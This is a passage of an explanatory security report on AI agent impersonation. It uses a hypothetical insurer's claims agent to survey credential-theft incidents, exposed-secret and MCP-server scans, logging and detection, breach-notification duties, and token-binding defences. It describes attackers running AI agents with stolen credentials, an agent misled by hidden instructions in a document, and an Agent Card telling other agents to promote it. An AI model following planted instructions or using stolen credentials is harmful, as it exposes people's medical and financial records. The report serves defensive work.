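It is unclear how much the AI agents decided for themselves. Microsoft says the attackers' agents used the stolen credentials to sign in to customers' tenants, making up to 2,900 attempts a minute. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* finds its own data consistent with that account, but describes scripted tools steered by a human operator. Both descriptions could be true, since an agent can write and run scripts while a person sets its goals. But an ordinary script could try one credential on a long list of tenants without using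 a language model.

### Secrets that developers published by mistake

The attackers in the Drift and ConnectWise cases first had to compromise a vendor, but others found credentials in public. Developers sometimes leave an application's secret in code they share on the website GitHub. On 5 November, Microsoft reported that attackers were using ARTEX to search GitHub for such secrets. AI agents then signed in as the applications and worked inside the organisations that had approved those applications.

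*Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that, from 28 October, attackers used a single internet address to sign in to customers' tenants with compromised application credentials that were still valid. In one case they took credentials and data from Azure Key Vaults, where companies keep passwords and keys, and from Azure storage, and also used the victim's Azure AI services. Todyl, another security company, had described activity from the same address a day earlier, so Microsoft is not the only source.

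In this case an AI agent impersonated a piece of software and data did leave, whereas ConnectWise's customers cannot yet be sure whether any of theirs did. This attack is also the easiest of these to imagine at the insurer. A developer building the claims agent might upload its code to a public page, forgetting that it contains the agent's secret. Anyone who found the secret could sign in as the claims agent until the insurer replaced the secret.

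But the identities that Microsoft describes belonged to OAuth applications, not to agents. The tenant that received the AI agent's requests checked the application's secret and found it correct, as it would have done for a human thief. It did not check whether the rightful holder had presented the secret.

The agents shortened the time available to respond. If an attacker needs weeks to find a secret and work out what it gives access to, the company may replace it first. The FBI warns that ARTEX causes a lot of noisy traffic, which may set off alarms, but that the attackers can finish before anyone coordinates a response. Short-lived tokens help little, because an attacker with the application's secret can keep requesting new ones.

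Attackers may also have chosen ordinary applications because companies have used them for years and have often given them broad access, whereas many agents are new and still have limited duties. If so, agents' identities will become more attractive targets as companies give agents more access, and attackers will not need to learn a new method.

### Moltbook: 1.5 million agent tokens exposed

The largest exposure of credentials in these cases involved AI agents on a social network rather than in a company's systems. On the network, called Moltbook, AI agents post, comment and send one another private messages. Its founder said AI had written all of its code.

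On 31 January 2026, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's entire database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database held 1.5 million tokens for the agents' accounts, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. The site's developers had left out the rules that should have restricted each visitor to certain records. Moltbook closed the main gaps within hours and the last ones early the next day.

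An outsider with one of the tokens could have posted and sent messages as the agent it belonged to, because Moltbook identified callers only by their tokens. Some of the private messages also contained keys for other services, including OpenAI's. An intruder could have used those services at the key owners' expense.

These are things an attacker could have done. Wiz looked at the data, changed one post to prove that it could, and then deleted what it had collected. It reports no misuse by anyone else, but that is weak evidence that none occurred, because another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same gap independently, and a criminal could have too.

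Moltbook also allowed false registrations. It claimed 1.5 million agents, but they belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. The site did not limit how many agents one person could register and could not check that an "agent" was an AI. Wiz found that people could post while posing as agents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* concludes that weak verification and careless handling of keys made large-scale impersonation possible.

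An insurer's directory would normally be stricter than Moltbook, since an administrator adds each agent. Moltbook mainly illustrates the risk of storing every agent's credential in one database. The insurer would face the same risk on a smaller scale if it kept the keys for its intake, claims and records agents in one badly protected place.

### How closely the cases match the claims agent

The cases divide the claims-agent scenario between them:

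| Case | Whose identity | Who used it | Confidential records taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims-agent scenario | An AI agent's | An unspecified attacker | Yes |
| Salesloft Drift | An AI chatbot's | Attackers with an automated tool | Yes, from numerous companies |
| ConnectWise | A vendor's applications' | AI agents and a human operator | Reports describe exploration and altered accounts |
| Secrets on GitHub | Ordinary applications' | AI agents | Yes, in at least one case |
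| Moltbook | AI agents' | Researchers | Only by researchers, who deleted them |

The Drift intrusion matches the scenario best, and an insurer could reasonably plan for the same thing to happen to its claims agent. The other cases support parts of the scenario. Attackers collect software credentials, and AI agents can use them quickly against many organisations. Moltbook's developers exposed agents' tokens as carelessly as other developers expose applications' secrets.

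No company's agent forged another agent's identity to obtain records in any of these cases. That would be agent impersonation in the strict sense, as it would be if the insurer's intake agent posed as the claims agent to obtain medical files. This could happen without anyone recognising it.

One reason is that agents often share credentials. If the intake agent and the claims agent use the same key, the records agent's log shows the same name for both. An investigator could see that a file was requested, but not which agent requested it. A token that names only the impersonated party would also fail to identify the agent that made the request.

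Requests from a commercial hosting company exposed the ConnectWise attack, because Cloud Backup's genuine requests came from private addresses inside Microsoft's cloud. Two agents at the same insurer may run on the same servers, in which case one posing as the other would send requests from the expected place. Those requests might also arrive during a normal working day and concern a real policyholder.

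Even a company that noticed something wrong might not describe it as agent impersonation. It could record the event as a leaked key, a misused service account or a fault in the intake agent, and all three might be accurate. To identify the event as impersonation, the insurer would need a separate credential for each agent and a log linking every request to the agent that made it and the claim that agent was working on.

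Poor records are one possible explanation, but forged agents may also be uncommon in practice while backup applications remain easy to exploit. An attacker who can steal such an application's key has little need to make one agent pose as another, because the key already gives access to every customer's mailboxes and files.

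## Surveys and counts of exposed agent credentials

Known intrusions are a poor guide to how many companies are vulnerable to agent impersonation, because some victims never notice and others never report it. Researchers have instead tried to measure the weaknesses that allow impersonation. Some survey companies about how they manage their agents, but the results depend on what employees know and will admit. Others count the credentials and servers that an outsider can find online. These counts don't rely on employees' answers, but they cover only what is public.

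### What McKinsey's 80 percent counts

McKinsey's playbook describing the forged claims agent also states that 80 percent of organisations have encountered "risky behaviors from AI agents". The interviewer on The McKinsey Podcast introduced the figure as "our research", but the reference list of an edited version credits it to a survey by SailPoint, which sells identity management software.

SailPoint's *AI agents* (2025) gives the details. The research firm Dimensional Research surveyed 353 people with security responsibilities at companies with at least 1,000 employees, and offered them a token payment. One question asked what their agents had done beyond their intended scope:

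| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Accessed unintended systems | 39% |
| Accessed inappropriate data | 33% |
| Allowed inappropriate data to be downloaded | 32% |
| Shared inappropriate data | 31% |
| Utilized the internet | 26% |
| Revealed access credentials | 23% |
| Ordered something | 16% |
| Other | 4% |
| Never performed an unintended action | 20% |

SailPoint got its 80 percent figure by subtracting the 20 percent who answered "never" from 100. A company therefore counts towards that figure even if the only thing its agent did wrong was use the internet when it wasn't supposed to. The question also had no "I don't know" option, although several others in the survey did.

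SailPoint does not state whether its 80 percent figure covers all respondents or only the 82 percent who said their company used agents. If it covers only those who used agents, it represents about 66 percent of the companies surveyed.

None of the survey's answer options describes impersonation. The closest, chosen by 23 percent, is that an agent revealed credentials, since anyone who obtained them could have posed as their holder. SailPoint (2025) writes in its press release that these agents "have been tricked", but trickery isn't part of the answer's wording. A respondent could have chosen that answer because an agent printed a key in an internal log.

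SailPoint's rewording of another result is more serious. When asked what makes agents a security risk, 38 percent of respondents chose "Can be used by an internal bad actor". The report's text presents this opinion as 38 percent having "reported incidents". The least-chosen risk, at 29 percent, was that an outsider could hack the agents.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's three figures

*Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, is more relevant to the insurer's problem. It found that 18 percent of companies are highly confident their identity systems can manage agents, 44 percent rely on static API keys, and 28 percent can trace an agent's actions to someone responsible.

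The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 285 IT and security professionals online in September and October 2025, according to its press release (2026). Strata Identity, which sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

The 18 percent figure measures confidence, not security. Another 35 percent were moderately confident, an answer that a careful insurer with good controls might well give.

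The 44 percent includes companies that "use or plan to use" static keys. On its website, Strata (2026) shortens this to "rely on". The share already using them could be much lower, because only 40 percent of the organisations had agents in production, while 31 percent were testing them and 19 percent planned to deploy them within a year. A company with one static key on a trial agent also counts the same as a company that uses such keys everywhere.

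Strata changed the third figure too. According to the Alliance's release, 28 percent can reliably trace actions "to a human or system" in all their environments, but Strata wrote that they can trace actions to "a human sponsor". At the insurer, a log that attributed a request to the claims system would satisfy the first wording but not the second. If the Alliance's wording is accurate, at most 28 percent can find a responsible person, and the share is probably lower.

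The Cloud Security Alliance has since published two more surveys, both for companies that sell security for agents. *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human actions* (2026), published in March for Aembit, found that 68 percent of organizations could not clearly tell the two apart. In April, the Alliance's survey for Token Security (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) found that 82 percent of organizations had unknown agents on their systems and 65 percent had had an incident involving agents in the past year.

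The April survey also gives a reason to doubt how well respondents know their own agents. TechIntelPro's *Cloud Security Alliance survey 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports that 68 percent were highly confident in their view of their agents. If the same people answered both questions, at least half were highly confident yet had discovered an agent they hadn't known about.

Survey figures about incidents are weaker evidence because people can report only what they have noticed. Answers about missing controls are more reliable, since a security manager has little reason to make up an admission that the company cannot trace its agents. But the samples were not random, and people worried about agents may be more likely to respond, so even the answers about controls are only a rough guide to companies in general.

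### Secrets in agents' configuration files

An agent that uses MCP usually has a configuration file listing the servers it may connect to, and developers often put the keys for those servers in the same file. If they publish the file with their code on GitHub, anyone can copy the keys. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 24,008 distinct secrets in such files, of which 2,117 (8.8 percent) were valid. GitGuardian sells software for finding exposed secrets, but it counted secrets in real files, so the result does not depend on how survey questions were worded.

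Carelessness causes some of these exposures, but setup instructions also contribute. GitGuardian found that popular setup guides for MCP often include instructions to put keys directly in the configuration file.

A secret is valid if it still works, whether its owner or a thief uses it. The ARTEX intrusions showed that attackers search GitHub for secrets. But a secret can be valid without having been misused, belonging to a company, or giving access to anything confidential.

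The danger depends partly on the kind of secret exposed. GitGuardian's report page lists the most common valid ones. Google API keys made up 19.2 percent, and keys for three web search and scraping services (Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave Search) made up another 34 percent. A thief could use a search key to run searches at its owner's expense, but could not normally use it to reach customer records. PostgreSQL connection strings, at 14 percent, are more worrying because they typically contain a database's address and login. That would be about 300 databases, though some may hold only a hobbyist's test data.

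The other 91 percent are not necessarily harmless. Help Net Security's *AI frenzy feeds credential chaos, secrets leak through code, tools, and infrastructure* reports that automated checks cannot validate some credentials that give meaningful access. According to GitGuardian, a company that dealt only with confirmed valid secrets would miss 46 percent of the critical ones. The 2,117 is therefore a minimum count of working secrets, but not of dangerous ones.

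Leaked secrets can also work for years. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that over 64 percent still worked in January 2026. One of its headlines applies that figure to all secrets leaked in 2022, a much broader claim. Even so, an insurer that published its claims agent's key by mistake could not count on the key expiring before someone found it.

In early 2026 GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in public workspaces for Moltbot, a personal AI agent since renamed OpenClaw. One was a token for the note-taking service Notion that gave access to a healthcare company's entire corporate documentation.

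Agents can also leak credentials through "skills", add-on packages of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined 17,022 skills and found leaks in 520, or 3.1 percent. Most of the vulnerable code printed a credential in a debugging message. An ordinary program would send that message to a log, but agent software often passes it to the language model, so a user might get the credential just by asking for it.

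Public code is a poor sample of what companies do, because a company such as an insurer would normally keep its agents' code private. GitGuardian found that internal repositories were six times as likely as public ones to contain a secret, and that 28 percent of incidents began outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira. An attacker would first have to get into the company's systems to find these secrets.

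An attack on software developers gave GitGuardian a rare view of private machines. The malicious code, Shai-Hulud 2, spread through packages that developers install and collected the secrets it found. The 6,943 machines held 33,185 distinct secrets, of which at least 3,760 were still valid. Each valid secret had on average about eight copies on the same machine. Few of these secrets may have belonged to agents, but an agent's key on such a machine would have been just as easy to take. The attack did not search the folders where agents keep their memory.

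### Agent servers open to the internet

Researchers have also scanned the internet for MCP servers. The results look contradictory until one checks which servers each scan included:

| Scan | Servers | Result | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, published May 2026 | 7,973 | 40.6% required no credential | Live servers, with or without a login |
| Censys, April 2026 | 12,520 | All answered without a login | Only servers that answered |
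| Padilla, July 2026 | 464 | 22.8% offered tools without any credential | One of four runs |
| Padilla, July 2026 | 414 | 91.8% lacked OAuth | Servers that the test program could audit |

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful scan because it included protected servers, so it can show what share of servers used each type of authentication. It found 3,233 open servers, while 29 percent of the servers scanned used a static token or key and 30 percent used OAuth. Most of the open servers in a random sample were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's customer database, which the company had meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

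Zhou and colleagues also provide missing evidence on false registration. Of the 2,428 MCP servers with OAuth, 1,118 (46 percent) advertised dynamic registration, which was rare among the ordinary authorization endpoints in Obsidian Security's test. Servers for agents appear to be much more open to unknown applicants, although some of the 1,118 were duplicates and 316 had strict company access controls that kept the researchers out. The researchers could fully test 119 servers and found at least one security flaw in each.

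Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted only servers that answered without a login, so it cannot give the share of all servers that are unprotected. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reports a smaller scan in which all 119 servers checked by hand listed their tools to anyone. Censys classified 1,056 servers as offering direct access to databases, based on the names of their tools and without running any of them. Some servers may be fakes. Censys thinks one called "prod-corp-mcp-server", which appeared to expose a company's production settings and API keys, was probably a decoy for attackers.

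*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports the most alarming figure, that 91.8 percent of the servers it audited lacked OAuth. In one passage it calls these servers "unauthenticated", though many asked for another credential, such as a fixed token. Some of those tokens were empty or easy to guess. The audit left out servers that refused the scanner's first requests, which were probably better protected. Within three days, 41.6 percent of the servers in one run of the audit had disappeared. Many of these were probably experiments, since a records server at an insurer would stay online for months.

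An open server is a different problem from impersonation. If an insurer's claims database required no credential, anyone could query it without posing as the claims agent. Servers with static keys are more relevant to impersonation, since a thief with the key would look like the genuine agent.

Agents that use A2A are much rarer on the public internet. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, checked 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid Agent Cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. This fits Glover's observation that most companies keep their agents internal, where a scan cannot detect them.

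Two reviewers classified 282 of the cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card told other agents to make its own agent their top recommendation, which is aggressive advertising rather than impersonation. The reviewers judged only the cards' text, so they would not have detected an impostor's card that copied a genuine one word for word.

### Why none of these figures is a rate of impersonation

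The direct counts are the most reliable findings because they don't depend on what the researchers or their sponsors hoped to find. Public MCP files contained at least 2,117 working secrets, and about 3,200 live servers required no credential. The finding that static keys are common is also fairly reliable, because it does not rest on Strata's survey alone. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53 percent relied on static keys or personal tokens and only 8.5 percent used OAuth. Zhou and colleagues found static credentials on 29 percent of live servers. The three figures describe different groups, so averaging them would be meaningless.

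The 80 percent figure is not a valid measure of risky behaviour, let alone of impersonation, and the 18 percent figure is valid only as a measure of opinion.

To calculate a rate of impersonation, researchers would need to know how many times systems accepted an impostor as an agent, and out of how many companies or requests. These studies count weaknesses instead, and nobody knows how often a weakness leads to an attack. The insurer could use a static key for years without anyone stealing it, or replace every static key with short-lived credentials and still lose records through a vendor, as Drift's customers did.

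Asking companies would not supply the missing number either. If only 28 percent can reliably trace what their agents do, most of the others could not tell an impostor's requests from those of the real claims agent.

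## What an impostor can take and how it is noticed

An insurer can estimate how much an impostor would take, though it cannot look up how likely it is to meet one. The file on the collision claim holds the accident report with both drivers' names and addresses, a doctor's bill with a diagnosis, the bank account for the payout and often a national identifier, such as a US Social Security number. After a leak, the policyholder can open a new bank account, but the medical details remain exposed.

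US state insurance regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which wrote a model data security law for states to adopt. The version in NAIC's *Statement for the Record* (2018) protects Social Security, driving licence and account numbers that can be linked to a person. It also protects health information that comes from a care provider or the consumer, including facts about a family member's health. Claimants count as consumers, so the other driver in a collision is protected even if they never bought a policy from the insurer.

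A claims handler normally opens the files of the people whose claims they are handling. The claims agent works for the whole department, so its credential opens every handler's files unless the insurer limits its access claim by claim.

An agent can also give employees access they should not have. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026), a product announcement from the security company SpecterOps, describes agents built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio that sign in to other systems with their maker's credentials. At the insurer, a trainee might be allowed to use such an agent but not to open medical files. If the agent's maker can open them, the trainee can get them by asking the agent, because the file store treats the request as the maker's.

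Each setting looks reasonable to its reviewer because the trainee needs the agent and the maker needs the files. Some agents are riskier still because they use the maker's credentials to answer anyone who has the link, without requiring a login. A colleague with permission to edit the agent can change its instructions to control what it does under the maker's name.

### How many files an impostor can read

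A simple formula gives the size of a theft:

**Files exposed = files read per hour × hours until the credential expires or the insurer revokes it**

An impostor that reads 600 files an hour could read 50 files with a token that lasts five minutes, or 432,000 with a key that stays valid for 30 days.

The calculation assumes that the impostor has the token for the token's whole lifetime, works without a break, and gets one new file with each request. It also assumes that the insurer has that many files and that nobody notices. Most of these assumptions make the result a worst case. For example, an impostor that copies the token halfway through its lifetime gets only 25 files.

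The result can also be too low. The Drift attackers requested up to 10,000 support cases in one query, and if the records agent allowed bulk requests like that, five minutes could be enough to copy the whole database. If the impostor has stolen the secret that the claims agent uses to obtain tokens, it can keep requesting records for as long as the secret lasts.

The insurer can reduce the loss by capping how many files an agent may read in an hour (a rate limit) or by letting it read only the files of open claims. The table compares the two. The last column assumes 200 open claims at the start, 50 new ones a day and one file per claim.

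| Time the credential works | 600 files an hour | Rate limit of 60 an hour | 600 an hour, open claims only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| One day | 14,400 | 1,440 | 250 |
| 30 days | 432,000 | 43,200 | 1,700 |

Restricting the agent to open claims does not reduce the loss in the five-minute theft, because the impostor runs out of time before reaching every open claim. Over 30 days, the restriction cuts the loss by more than 99 percent. A token tied to a single claim would do better in every row, since it would expose only one file however long it lasted.

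A rate limit set below the genuine agent's busiest hour would delay claims. The limit should apply to the agent as a whole, or an impostor could get round it by using several tokens at once. The impostor and the genuine agent then share one allowance, so if the claims agent hits its limit on a quiet afternoon, someone may be impersonating it.

### Why the log names the wrong party

If a thief used the claims agent's token to read 50 files, the records agent's log would hold 50 ordinary-looking entries for the claims agent. Misuse of a shared account is even harder to trace, because several agents and people appear under one name.

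The problem gets worse when agents hand work to other software. Shamir describes a user whose request to an agent starts an automated workflow, which then starts another workflow with its own stored login. The last system in the chain may make its decision without any information about the user. At the insurer, that system's log would show the owner of the stored login, and an investigator who trusted the entry would question the wrong employee.

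In one of McKinsey's examples, a bank's customer support agent sends a transaction history to an outside fraud-detection agent and includes personal details that agent does not need. The leak goes unnoticed because nobody logs the exchange. McKinsey recommends recording an agent's prompts, decisions, intermediate reasoning and outputs as well as its actions.

Such a record would help the insurer investigate a takeover, because it would contain the document with the hidden instructions. It would show nothing about a thief with a stolen token, whose software runs on another machine and writes nothing to the insurer's logs. But if the records agent logged a request from the claims agent, and the claims agent has no record of sending it, someone else probably did. To compare the logs, the insurer would have to give each request an identifier that appears in both.

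The records agent's own log must contain at least five details to expose an impostor. "Runtime" here means the machine and the running copy of the software that sent the request.

| Log entry | Genuine request | Thief with a copied token | Claims agent misled by a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Claims agent | Claims agent | Claims agent |
| Runtime | The insurer's claims server | An unknown machine | The insurer's claims server |
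| Delegating person | Handler assigned to the claim | The handler named in the token, who may be off duty | Handler assigned to the claim |
| Claim number | Open claim by the same policyholder | Missing, or unrelated to the file | Open claim by someone else |
| Decision and reason | Allowed: file belongs to the claim | Refused: no matching claim | Refused: file belongs to another person |

The sender is the same in every column, so a log that records only the sender cannot reveal an impostor. The other details help only if the caller cannot make them up. The records agent's server should itself record where the connection came from, take the person's name from the signed token, and look up the claim number in the claims system. A thief who knows a real claim number could still request the matching file, and the runtime would then be the only detail that looked wrong.

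The insurer should log refusals too, since a series of them may be the first visible sign of an attack. It should leave tokens out of the log, because anyone who could read it could copy them. Prompts often contain medical details, so a log that includes prompts needs the same protection as the claim files.

### Signs of an impostor

In guidance from July 2026, Datadog explains that agents' sign-ins appear in Microsoft Entra's logs in the same format as those of ordinary applications. A company that already monitors its applications can therefore monitor its agents the same way. The simplest sign of impersonation is a request from an unexpected place. This sign exposed the ConnectWise attack, but it would not expose an impostor on the agent's own servers.

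Datadog's main advice on detection is to raise an alert when someone adds a credential to a blueprint, the step that gave the attackers control in the demonstrations by Compass and Datadog. This alert is useful because such additions should be rare, and each should match a planned change. Entra records the same event when someone adds a credential to an ordinary application, so one alert can cover both.

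The alert works only in the tenant that owns the blueprint. In Datadog's scenario, the parent company could have seen the new credential, but the subsidiary whose agent the attacker took over could not. The subsidiary's sign-in logs do show when an outside blueprint has signed in with a secret, which is easier to steal than a certificate. But a secret doesn't appear in those logs until it is used, so an attacker could add a spare one and keep it hidden until needed. Datadog suggests that companies recreate an outside blueprint in their own tenant where they can, so that they control the credentials and can see any that someone adds.

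Another approach is to look for unusual behaviour, such as an agent suddenly reading far more files than before. Microsoft has announced a feature to detect risky agents, but Datadog could not tell whether it was fully working, because Microsoft's documentation described all of the feature's detections as "offline". Microsoft also uses that word for detections it calculates after a sign-in rather than during it, so the alerts may just arrive late. A late alert could limit the damage from a 30-day key, but a five-minute token would probably have expired by then.

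SpecterOps' BloodHound Enterprise reads a company's settings and draws a graph of who can use or change each agent, which identity the agent acts under, and what that identity can reach. At the insurer, the graph might show that a developer who left the claims team still owns the blueprint.

The map shows routes that an impostor could take, but not whether anyone is taking them. It is also incomplete by design. Shamir explains that the product includes only links it can confirm, and for now omits several kinds, such as who shares a stored connection. This keeps false leads off the map, but the insurer cannot take a missing route as proof that an agent is safe.

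Neither Datadog nor Shamir reports how many attacks these methods catch or how often they raise false alarms. The insurer would have to measure both on its own agents, for instance by having a tester use a copied token and checking whether anyone notices.

### False alarms

Odd behaviour is harder to detect in agents than in employees. A handler who opens 300 files at three in the morning is suspicious, but an agent may do so every night. The claims agent might open ten times as many files as usual after a hailstorm, and a six-car crash could lead it to request six people's histories for one claim. Its behaviour might also change suddenly because the insurer switched to a new language model.

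Even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms if impostors are rare. Suppose the claims agent makes 432,000 genuine requests a month and the detector wrongly flags one in a thousand, or 432. If an impostor makes 50 requests that month and the detector catches 45, fewer than one alarm in ten is real.

Grouping the alarms would help, because 45 in five minutes stand out against a background of about 14 a day. An impostor who spread the same 50 requests over the month would be much harder to find.

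The insurer can avoid part of the problem by relying on fixed rules instead of typical behaviour. For example, a request for a file with no open claim is wrong however busy the day is. The insurer could also plant a file for a policyholder who does not exist and investigate any request for it, since no genuine claim should lead to that file. Neither check would catch an impostor that reads only files the claims agent has reason to open, which is why the runtime and the missing entry in the claims agent's own log matter.

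### Shutting the impostor out

Once the insurer finds an impostor, it has to stop the credential from working. In an emergency, the priority is to disable the agent or blueprint. According to Datadog, staff can do this in Entra's administration site, but in July 2026 they could delete an agent or blueprint only through Microsoft's programming interface.

If the impostor has the credential for the claims agent's blueprint, the insurer should disable the blueprint as well as the agent, replace the stolen credential, and remove any credentials the impostor added. If the blueprint belongs to an outside company, the insurer can disable its own agents, but only the outside company can remove the credential.

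Even after the insurer has disabled the agent, a system that checks only a token's signature and expiry date will keep accepting tokens that Entra has already issued until they expire. To refuse them sooner, the records agent would have to check each token with the issuer or keep a list of tokens to refuse.

McKinsey recommends running agents in self-contained environments so that a company can isolate one immediately. Isolation works against a takeover, because the harmful requests come from the genuine agent, but it does nothing to stop a thief who uses a copied token elsewhere. In that case, the insurer could even isolate its agent and wrongly think the attack was over.

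Stopping the claims agent also stops claims processing. ConnectWise's customers had a similar disruption when they lost their backup service for 11 days. McKinsey advises companies to rehearse such failures and have a fallback ready for every critical agent. The insurer's fallback could be enough trained handlers to process urgent claims by hand. Without one, managers may hesitate to switch the agent off, and delay matters at 600 files an hour.

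### Whom the insurer must tell

The insurer's legal duties depend on where it operates, what it sells and whose data the impostor read. These are the main deadlines:

| Rules | Who must be told | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US health-privacy rules (HIPAA) | The people affected, and the media if the breach affects more than 500 residents of a state | 60 days from discovery |
| HIPAA, 500 or more people | US health department | 60 days |
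| HIPAA, fewer than 500 people | US health department | 60 days after the end of the calendar year |
| NAIC model law | State insurance commissioner | 72 hours after the insurer determines that an event occurred |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible |
| GDPR, high risk | The people affected | Without undue delay |

HIPAA requires notice "without unreasonable delay", and the 60-day deadlines are the maximum. The law applies to health insurers, most care providers and the companies that handle medical records for them. It generally doesn't cover a company that sells only car insurance, even though the company's files contain diagnoses. If the insurer also ran a health plan, HIPAA would cover the plan's records.

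Under the US health department's *Breach Notification Rule*, improper access to medical records counts as a breach unless the company can show a low probability that the records were compromised. One factor in judging that probability is whether the outsider actually acquired or viewed the records. Good logs can therefore reduce the number of people the insurer has to notify. Suppose the claims agent read 2,000 files on the day an impostor read 50. If the insurer could not tell from the log which agent read which files, it might have to treat all 2,050 as exposed.

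HIPAA and the NAIC model law make an exception for encrypted data. The exception is unlikely to help after an impersonation, because the records agent decrypts a file before sending it to a caller it trusts.

The model law has force only where a state has adopted it. The consultancy Wipfli reports in *Cyber regulations reach insurance industry with NAIC insurance data security model law* that at least 22 states have their own version, and that most of these require notice within three days. The versions differ; Alabama's, for example, allows three business days instead of 72 hours, according to a draft survey by CIAB (2020), a trade association for insurance brokers.

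An insurer must notify its home state's commissioner however many people are affected. It must notify another state's commissioner if the event involves at least 250 of that state's residents and either could cause material harm or requires notice to another government body. An impostor reading 600 files an hour, each about a different resident of one state, would reach 250 in 25 minutes and HIPAA's threshold of 500 in 50 minutes. With the five-minute token from the earlier calculation, it could read only 50 files, below both thresholds.

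The NAIC model law lists 13 items for the insurer to report as far as it can, including how the data got out, how long the system was compromised and who was responsible. Identifying who was responsible is difficult if only the claims agent appears in the log. The insurer may update its report, and must keep records of the event for at least five years. Health insurers that comply with HIPAA are exempt from the model law's requirements for a security programme, but must still notify the commissioner.

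For a breach at a supplier, the period starts the day after the supplier reports the breach or the insurer otherwise learns of it, whichever is sooner. A vague warning, like Salesloft's first alert to Drift customers, could lead to a dispute over the start date.

The model law leaves notices to consumers to each state's general breach law. NAIC's *Project History* (2017) notes that about 48 states had such laws, often with different requirements, so an insurer could have to send several versions of the same letter after one leak. NAIC is developing a shared portal for insurers' notices to commissioners, but a security incident at NAIC in June 2026 has renewed concern about whether the portal would keep them safe, according to Carlton Fields' *Around the Track* (2026).

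If the insurer has customers in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), also applies. Article 33 requires the insurer to notify the authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The notice must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the insurer's response, with approximate numbers of people and records where possible. The insurer can supply the details in stages, but must explain the delay if it gives notice after more than 72 hours. It must also document every breach, including those it need not report.

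The insurer must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high, as the lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* explains. The risk could well be high with diagnoses and bank details. If a breach crosses borders within the EU, *Guidelines 9/2022* (2022) from the EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, direct the company to notify its lead authority.

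The EU may relax these rules. The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and having companies report only the more serious breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The member states' governments also support 96 hours, Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports. Parliament had not yet settled its position when the governments agreed theirs in October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The insurer still has 72 hours until a final text takes effect.

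## Tests of stronger identity and permission checks

The insurer would have little to report to any regulator if the records agent refused the impostor's first request. Refusing it requires all four checks, and no single standard supplies all of them. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) measured nine identity and permission standards against eight requirements for controlling agents, and none met all eight. They relied on their own reading of the standards, and their company, VotalAI, sells software that fills the gaps. But most of the parts already exist, and since 2025 several research teams have combined them in prototypes and attacked those prototypes.

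### Making a copied token useless

The simplest protection is a credential that soon expires. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft guide for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, calls fixed API keys an "antipattern" for agents and recommends short-lived credentials that software renews automatically.

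A thief can still use a five-minute token for five minutes, so the insurer also needs to check who is presenting it. One way is to give each running program its own identity, known as a workload identity. SPIFFE, a widely used standard for these identities, could work like this at the insurer:

1. The claims agent starts up on the insurer's server without a stored password.
2. An identity service checks which program is running, on which machine and with which settings.
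3. If the answers match the insurer's rules, the service gives the agent a short-lived certificate in its name and a private key for signing messages. Anyone can check the signatures with the public key in the certificate.
4. The service repeats the check and replaces the certificate before it expires.

The private key stays on the claims server. Some servers have a security chip that signs messages without revealing the key to any software. Kasselman and colleagues also forbid giving the language model access to credentials, so that text in a claimant's document cannot cause the claims agent to print its key.

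The claims agent can use mutual TLS to prove that it holds the key. In mutual TLS, both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates, whereas on an ordinary website only the server does. The authorization server ties the token to the claims agent's certificate, and the records agent refuses the token if the connection uses a different certificate. This works poorly if a company gateway decrypts the traffic and opens a new connection, because the records agent then sees the gateway's certificate.

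DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", avoids that problem by sending the proof with each request. When the claims agent asks for a token, it signs the request, and the authorization server writes a fingerprint of the agent's public key into the token. Each time the agent uses the token, it adds a freshly signed statement containing the address it is calling, the time and a number it never uses twice. The records agent checks that the key used to sign the statement matches the fingerprint.

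If a thief copies the claims agent's token from a log and sends it to the records agent, the records agent refuses the request. The token is genuine and unexpired, but the thief cannot sign a new statement without the private key. Copying an old statement as well would not help, provided the records agent keeps a record of the numbers it has already accepted. DPoP's statement does not cover the content of a request, but another standard, HTTP Message Signatures, can. The records agent could then detect that an intermediary had swapped one policyholder's name for another's.

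All these methods fail if the attacker can use the key. In one of Dantuluri and Sundi's tests, a stolen token worked once the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity. The ConnectWise attackers could similarly sign statements in the application's name. A security chip prevents an attacker from copying the key, but malicious software on the claims server could still use the chip to sign.

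### Finding out who is behind an agent

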